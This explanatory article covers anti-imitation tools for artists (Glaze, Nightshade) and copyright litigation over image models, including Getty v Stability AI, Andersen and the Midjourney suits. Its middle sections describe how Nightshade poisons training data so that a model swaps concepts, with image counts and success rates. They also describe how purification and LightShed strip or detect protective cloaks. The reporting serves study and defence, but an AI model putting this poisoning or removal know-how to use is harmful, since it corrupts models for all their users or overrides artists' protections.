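Here $x$ is the artwork, $\delta$ is the cloak, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy in style $T$. The encoder $\Phi$ turns each picture into numbers, and $p$ limits how visible the cloak can be. The artwork and its copy show the same subject and differ mostly in style, so the small change that $p$ allows is used to alter style rather than anything else.

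The team tested Glaze on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked artists to judge the imitations. For four living artists who had lent their work, the judges rated the protection successful 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent without Glaze. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87.2 percent of artists still rated the protection successful. Over 92 percent of the 1,156 artists surveyed found Glaze's changes to the art small enough to accept. These ratings come from the artists Glaze is meant to protect, but the team recruited them through professional networks, and most already worried about AI.

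Nightshade, from the same group, targets developers who collect pictures from the web to train base models. A Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, but its features resemble those of a cat. Enough such pictures in the training data spoil the model for all its users, who get cats when they ask for dogs. Nightshade's creators present it as a deterrent to companies that ignore artists' requests to leave their work out of training data.

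The *Nightshade* attack (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) worked on four models with about 100 altered pictures per subject, while simply mislabelling pictures took 500 to 1,000. With 200 altered pictures, it succeeded more than 84 percent of the time. The damage also spread to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons too. After around 250 separate attacks, SDXL could not produce meaningful pictures of anything.

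An attack can work with so few pictures because most subjects make up a tiny part of the training data. But the figure of 100 comes from small training runs, in which the team trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated the other three, including SDXL, with 100,000 each. In the model trained from scratch, an attack needed altered pictures equal to about 2 percent of the clean ones on related subjects. If the same share held for LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, an attacker would need about 12,500 altered pictures for "dragon" and 1,400 for "alien". Many artists acting together could supply that many, but one artist's portfolio would have little effect.

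### Removing the protection

A cloak has to work against every way someone might later fine-tune a model. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against an imitator who uses ordinary software. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected and unprotected versions of 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary.

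Crowdworkers then compared the imitations in pairs. They should have preferred the imitation trained on protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

Glaze protected art less well than its developers had reported, even before anyone tried to defeat it. When the model was fine-tuned with a standard program instead of the one from the original tests, the crowdworkers preferred the imitation of protected art 30 percent of the time, while the original results implied at most 10 percent. Cleaning the pictures first with existing image-enhancement tools raised the typical figure above 40 percent for all three kinds of protection. The best cleaning method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists, at 42.2 and 43.5 percent.

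These figures show that the protection lost most but not quite all of its effect. Hönig and colleagues also report that imitators can match or beat the unprotected result by trying four methods and keeping the best picture each time. An imitator could realistically work this way, but the comparison is uneven because the unprotected model got only one attempt. Some artists kept much more protection than others, often because the model imitated them badly in the first place, but artists have no way of knowing whether they are in that group.

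Glaze's developers had objected to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, because its evaluation relied on automatic scores and it performed poorly on contemporary artists' images. To address both points, Hönig and colleagues used human judges and included lesser-known living artists. Their judges were not artists, and most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in protection tools. The researchers argue that ordinary buyers' opinions also matter, since artists can lose work to imitations that satisfy customers.

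That study did not cover Nightshade. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues introduced LightShed, which learns to recognise the patterns such tools add to pictures and then removes them. They reported that it identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy. This weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, since a developer who can find the altered pictures can also leave them out of training.

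Hönig and colleagues told the tools' developers about their findings before publishing. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they designed to resist the specific methods in the study. Artists can use the new version on future work, but it can't protect pictures that imitators have already downloaded.

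## What have courts decided about image models and copyright?

Tools like Glaze can't take an artist's work out of a model that has already learned from it, so some rights holders have sued instead. Suppose a photographer finds that a company trained an open model on one of their pictures. A court might have to answer four separate questions:

- Did the company infringe copyright when it copied the picture for training?
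- Are the finished weights themselves a copy of the picture?
- Does a picture that the model generates infringe copyright?
- If it does, who is responsible: the developer, the site that shares the model, or the user who typed the prompt?

The photographer could win on one of these and lose on the others. The best-known judgment, the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), is mostly about the weights, because Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs before the trial ended.

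### Copying during training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of scraping millions of them from its websites to train Stable Diffusion. Nobody disputed that training involves copying in the ordinary sense. The pictures were stored on Amazon's servers, and graphics processors made temporary copies of them in memory during each round of training. Stability AI admitted that the training pictures included at least some of Getty's copyright works, and that the English-language part of LAION's collection has about 12.3 million items from Getty.

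The trial took place in London in June 2025. Shortly before closing arguments, Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law doesn't cover copying done elsewhere. It also dropped its claim that particular generated pictures infringed copyright, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The same prompts still work on downloaded copies of the weights. A third claim, over Getty's database rights, depended on the other two, so Getty dropped it too.

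In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court did not decide whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful, because Getty abandoned the relevant claims during the trial. Getty had pursued them through most of an expensive trial, so the judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed them outright. But she required the order to state that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later present the dismissal as a ruling on their merits.

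Getty is making the training claim again in the United States. It dropped a case in Delaware and filed a new one in the Northern District of California, which was at the pre-trial stage at the end of 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025). Getty says it will use the British court's findings of fact in its US case, according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025).

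Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has brought a newer case in a California federal court. It alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

The American cases are likely to depend on fair use, the exception that Ogbogu Kalu expected to cover his model of Hollie Mengert's style. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted this defence for language models trained on books. One, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that training would often be unlawful where such evidence existed. That warning may matter more for pictures than for books, since a company that needs a stock photograph can generate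 one instead of licensing it.

A German court has ruled on an earlier step, the copying done to build a dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that publishes links to pictures along with their captions, for downloading one of his pictures to check whether it matched its caption. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that a copyright exception for scientific research covered the download. The court did not decide whether a company may train a commercial model on the linked pictures.

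### Are the weights an "infringing copy"?

British law separates making an unlawful copy from dealing in one. Someone who imports pirated DVDs to sell can infringe copyright without having copied anything. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, and that it therefore didn't matter where the model had been trained.

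Stability AI replied that the word "article" covers only physical objects, which would exclude a file downloaded from the internet. Smith disagreed. The Act treats storing a work electronically "in any medium" as copying it, and courts usually read British statutes as covering later technology, such as cloud storage. If an article had to be physical, authors would also lose this protection whenever people traded copies electronically.

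Stability AI's other objection was that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights don't contain any of Getty's pictures. Getty answered that the test under the Act is how an article was made, whatever it contains afterwards. It relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the judge found that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Getty argued that a model, like the chip, could be an infringing copy without keeping what was copied.

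Smith accepted that even a very brief copy would be enough, but held that the article must have contained a copy at some point, as the memory chip had. During training, the copies were on the servers and graphics processors. The weights changed in response to those copies but never contained one. She therefore rejected the claim, describing the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

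Getty had also warned of a loophole that would let a company copy works abroad and then bring the resulting model into Britain. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This adds little to her main argument, because it assumes that the weights aren't an infringing copy. The loophole also seems real, since on her reading a developer can train in a country with permissive rules and release the weights in Britain without liability under these provisions, as long as the weights contain no copies.

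### What the appeal could change

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, because no court had considered the point before and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that Getty was asking the court to find Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright in the United Kingdom.

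Smith made findings of fact in case she was wrong about the law, and these would support much of the rest of Getty's case if it wins on the meaning of "infringing copy". She found that downloading the weights counts as importing them, that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL many times, perhaps millions, and that Stability AI was responsible for distributing both through Hugging Face.

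The outcome would be different for DreamStudio, Stability AI's own image-generation website. Smith found that using it imports nothing, because it runs on servers outside the United Kingdom and never sends users the weights. A win for Getty would therefore make a developer liable for giving the weights away but not for renting out access to them from abroad. That would give developers a strong reason to stop releasing open models in Britain, whether or not open models copy more than closed ones.

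### The artists' case in California

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway. In their first complaint, they conceded that a generated picture was unlikely to match any particular training picture closely. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of that complaint.

The artists then argued instead that the model itself is an infringing copy because it contains their works in compressed form. They cited a statement by Stability AI's then chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024, Orrick let this theory proceed, reasoning that a model can contain a work even if it stores the work only as a mathematical representation. He also let the artists pursue a claim that Stability AI, by distributing the model,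 had induced others to infringe their copyright.

This was a ruling on whether the case could continue. At that stage, an American judge assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The next major step is a summary judgment hearing on 17 February 2027, where each side can argue that the evidence is so clear that some or all of the claims don't need a trial.

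The two cases conflict less than people often suggest, because the courts considered different claims. The artists in California claim that the weights contain copies of their works, and Orrick had to decide whether that claim made legal sense. Getty told the court in London that it was not claiming this about its own works, so Smith heard no such claim.

A German case about text gives some idea of what happens when a claimant does prove it. A week after Smith's judgment, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics almost word for word.

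### What extracted images do to both arguments

One of Stability AI's strongest arguments in London was that its model's weights are too small to hold all the training pictures. Thomas Brox, a computer scientist whose evidence Smith accepted, compared the LAION-5B collection, at about 220 terabytes, with the 3.44-gigabyte weights file for the first Stable Diffusion, which is about 64,000 times smaller. This difference also rules out the claim that the file could recreate every one of them.

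But the size of the file doesn't rule out that it holds some of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues extracted 109 training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the model stored each one as a latent of 16,384 numbers, with two bytes per number, they would take up

$$109 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 \approx 3.6 \text{ million bytes}$$

or about a tenth of one percent of the file. Networks don't store pictures this neatly, so the sum shows only that there is plenty of room.

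When a model reproduces a photograph almost exactly, most of the detail must come from the weights, because the caption is too short to supply it and the random starting grid is unrelated to the photograph. This is hard to reconcile with Smith's broadest statement, that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She recorded in the judgment that the technical experts on both sides had agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce "images that are nearly identical" to training images.

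The judge's decision still makes sense on the evidence she had, because Getty did not show that the model had memorized any of its works and told the court that it didn't need to. A later claimant could accept her reading of the Act and still argue that the weights hold a copy of one particular photograph, just as the memory chip held a copy. The claimant would first need to extract the photograph, and would also have to sue over the right version of the model, since Webster found only a handful of near-exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2.

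The same research weakens the California artists' theory, which is too broad in the other direction. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues could not extract any of the 10,000 most unusual images in the training set. A picture's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the weights contain it. The weights are much more likely to contain a comic strip that people have reposted hundreds of times than a painting that appeared once on the artist's own website. A model's ability to imitate an artist's style is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a style without storing any one picture.

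Stability AI can also argue that a picture isn't in the model if extracting it takes the exact caption and hundreds of attempts. American law defines a copy fairly broadly, as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a machine. That definition doesn't require the process to be easy, but a court might reasonably doubt that a work is fixed in a file that reproduces it only once in 500 tries.

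It makes sense for courts to ask separately for each work whether a model's weights contain a copy of it. This would suit neither side well, because developers couldn't rely on a general rule that weights are not copies, and a class of thousands of artists would face the likelihood that the model memorized the work of very few of them.

The appeal in London won't settle this either. Getty argues that the way the model was made is enough by itself, so the Court of Appeal can decide the case without considering whether anyone can extract a picture.

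### The watermarks

Getty did win part of its trade mark claim over Stable Diffusion's outputs. The model sometimes drew distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock print across their sample photographs, because it had learned from many pictures that carried them. Smith found that Stability AI had infringed trade marks in a few cases, and called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

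| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 1, through Stability AI's hosted services | infringement, based on two example pictures | none established |
| 1, from CompVis' download pages | Stability AI not responsible | Stability AI not responsible |
| 2 | none established | infringement, based on one example picture |
| 1.6 and SDXL | no evidence of a British user generating one | no evidence of a British user generating one |

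The findings rest on three pictures, and Smith wrote that it was impossible to know how many similar ones people had generated. The table is also consistent with how the models were trained. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a training set filtered to remove watermarked pictures, though the filter evidently missed some with Getty's own watermark. In its experiments, Getty could not get that version to produce any iStock watermarks.

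Getty had also claimed that the watermarks damaged its reputation or let Stability AI profit from that reputation. Smith rejected this because a watermark makes a picture useless to most people, who would throw it away, and because nothing suggested that Stability AI wanted the watermarks. She refused Getty additional damages and refused Stability AI permission to appeal the findings against it.

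By December 2025, Stability AI had given the court an undertaking and retired every version of the models concerned, but copies that people downloaded earlier can still generate watermarks.

Both companies claimed to have won. According to Lewis Silkin, Getty emphasised that the model's provider, not its users, was responsible for the watermarks. That finding is useful to trade mark owners, but the court didn't decide who is responsible for a generated picture that infringes copyright, because Getty had dropped that claim.

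### Who released the model?

The part of the judgment in the table's second row matters most for open models. Stability AI paid for the computing power used to train the first Stable Diffusion, took part in its development and announced its launch. Its chief executive called the model "our" model in emails to possible investors. But the weights appeared on pages belonging to CompVis, the university research group, and the licence named two researchers and other contributors as the copyright owners.

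Getty argued that Stability AI had been in charge of the release, but the High Court found that the evidence showed a collaboration. Stability AI had linked to CompVis' pages from its own website, which told people where to find the model but did not mean that Stability AI had published it there. Smith added that funding, commissioning or even procuring someone else's infringement would not make a company directly liable for it.

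Getty could have argued that Stability AI and CompVis were jointly liable, but it expressly ruled this out before the trial. A claimant who does argue it might get further. Even so, the finding shows that when an open model comes from several organisations with different roles, as many do, a rights holder has to work out which of them did the legally relevant act. It may have been a university group with little money.

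An engineer at Hugging Face anticipated a version of this problem two weeks before the public release. In a chat, he worried that someone would take the open model without its safeguards, generate something horrible and post it as the work of "Stable Diffusion". He also worried that it would be hard to tell the research model apart from the company's filtered service, and suggested giving them different names.

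### The film studios against Midjourney

The main dispute about copyright in outputs concerns Midjourney. Disney and Universal sued the company in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September. Midjourney's model isn't open, so the dispute will be more relevant to hosted services than to downloaded weights.

The studios allege that Midjourney trained its model on their films and programmes without permission, and that subscribers can get recognisable pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions by asking for them. Midjourney argues in its defence that training is fair use and that its terms of service require users to respect other people's rights.

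Characters are a good choice for testing whether outputs infringe, because American copyright law can protect a distinctive character separately from any one picture of it. The studios therefore don't have to match a generated picture to a frame of film, and they claim that even a new picture of Darth Vader infringes. Most of these pictures would not count as copies under the extraction studies' criteria, because the pose and background are new.

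In August 2026, the dispute turned to secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. A court order in September dealt with Midjourney's training data. That data matters to the claim about outputs as well as the claim about training, because a record of the studios' films in it would help prove that the company had access to the characters.

### Responsibility for what users generate

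US courts can hold a company responsible in three main ways when a user's prompt produces an infringing picture. The company may be directly liable if a court decides that it, and not the user, made the copy. It may be contributorily liable if it knowingly encouraged or helped the user to infringe. It may be vicariously liable if it profited directly from the infringement and could have stopped it.

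Midjourney is exposed on all three because its computers make the picture, it can see and block prompts, and it charges a subscription. The developer of an open model is much less exposed once someone has downloaded the weights. The user's own computer then makes the picture, and the developer can't see or stop it and usually earns nothing from it. That mostly leaves the claim that the developer encouraged infringement, which is why the inducement claim in the Californian artists' case is important for open models.

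In the first half of 2026, the US Supreme Court also limited contributory liability for internet service providers, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). The decision doesn't automatically protect model developers, because training a model on the works in question is quite different from supplying an internet connection. A model hub that only stores other people's files seems more like an internet provider.

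European law may be moving the other way for hosted services. An adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be responsible when Gemini's answers infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow its advisers, and the case is about text.

People who fine-tune an open model may face the greatest legal risk. In the Medusa case, the Shanghai court ordered the user who had trained and shared the LoRA to pay, but not the platform. In the Ultraman case, the court held a platform whose homepage had a section for such characters partly responsible. Both results fit a rule that bases liability on who chose the pictures and who promoted the result.

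Getty lacked evidence that Stability AI had copied its pictures in the United Kingdom to train its model. A British hobbyist who trains a LoRA at home couldn't use the same defence, because they copy the pictures onto a computer in the United Kingdom. British law has an exception for data mining, but it covers only non-commercial research, and training a model to draw somebody else's character for fun or for sale probably wouldn't qualify.

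The LoRA file is also more likely than a base model to count as an infringing copy. Stable Diffusion was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and memorized very few of them. A LoRA may have been trained on the same twenty screenshots hundreds of times, and models trained on small sets reproduce their training pictures far more often. Under Smith's reading of the Act, a rights holder who can recover one of those screenshots from the file would have an argument that Getty never made.

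American law generally protects model hubs from damages over their users' uploads if they take down infringing material after a valid notice. A notice against a LoRA is stronger if the file itself counts as a copy. Character owners can act before courts settle that question. Most LoRA pages show sample pictures of what the model can draw, and an owner can ask the hub to remove those as ordinary infringing images.
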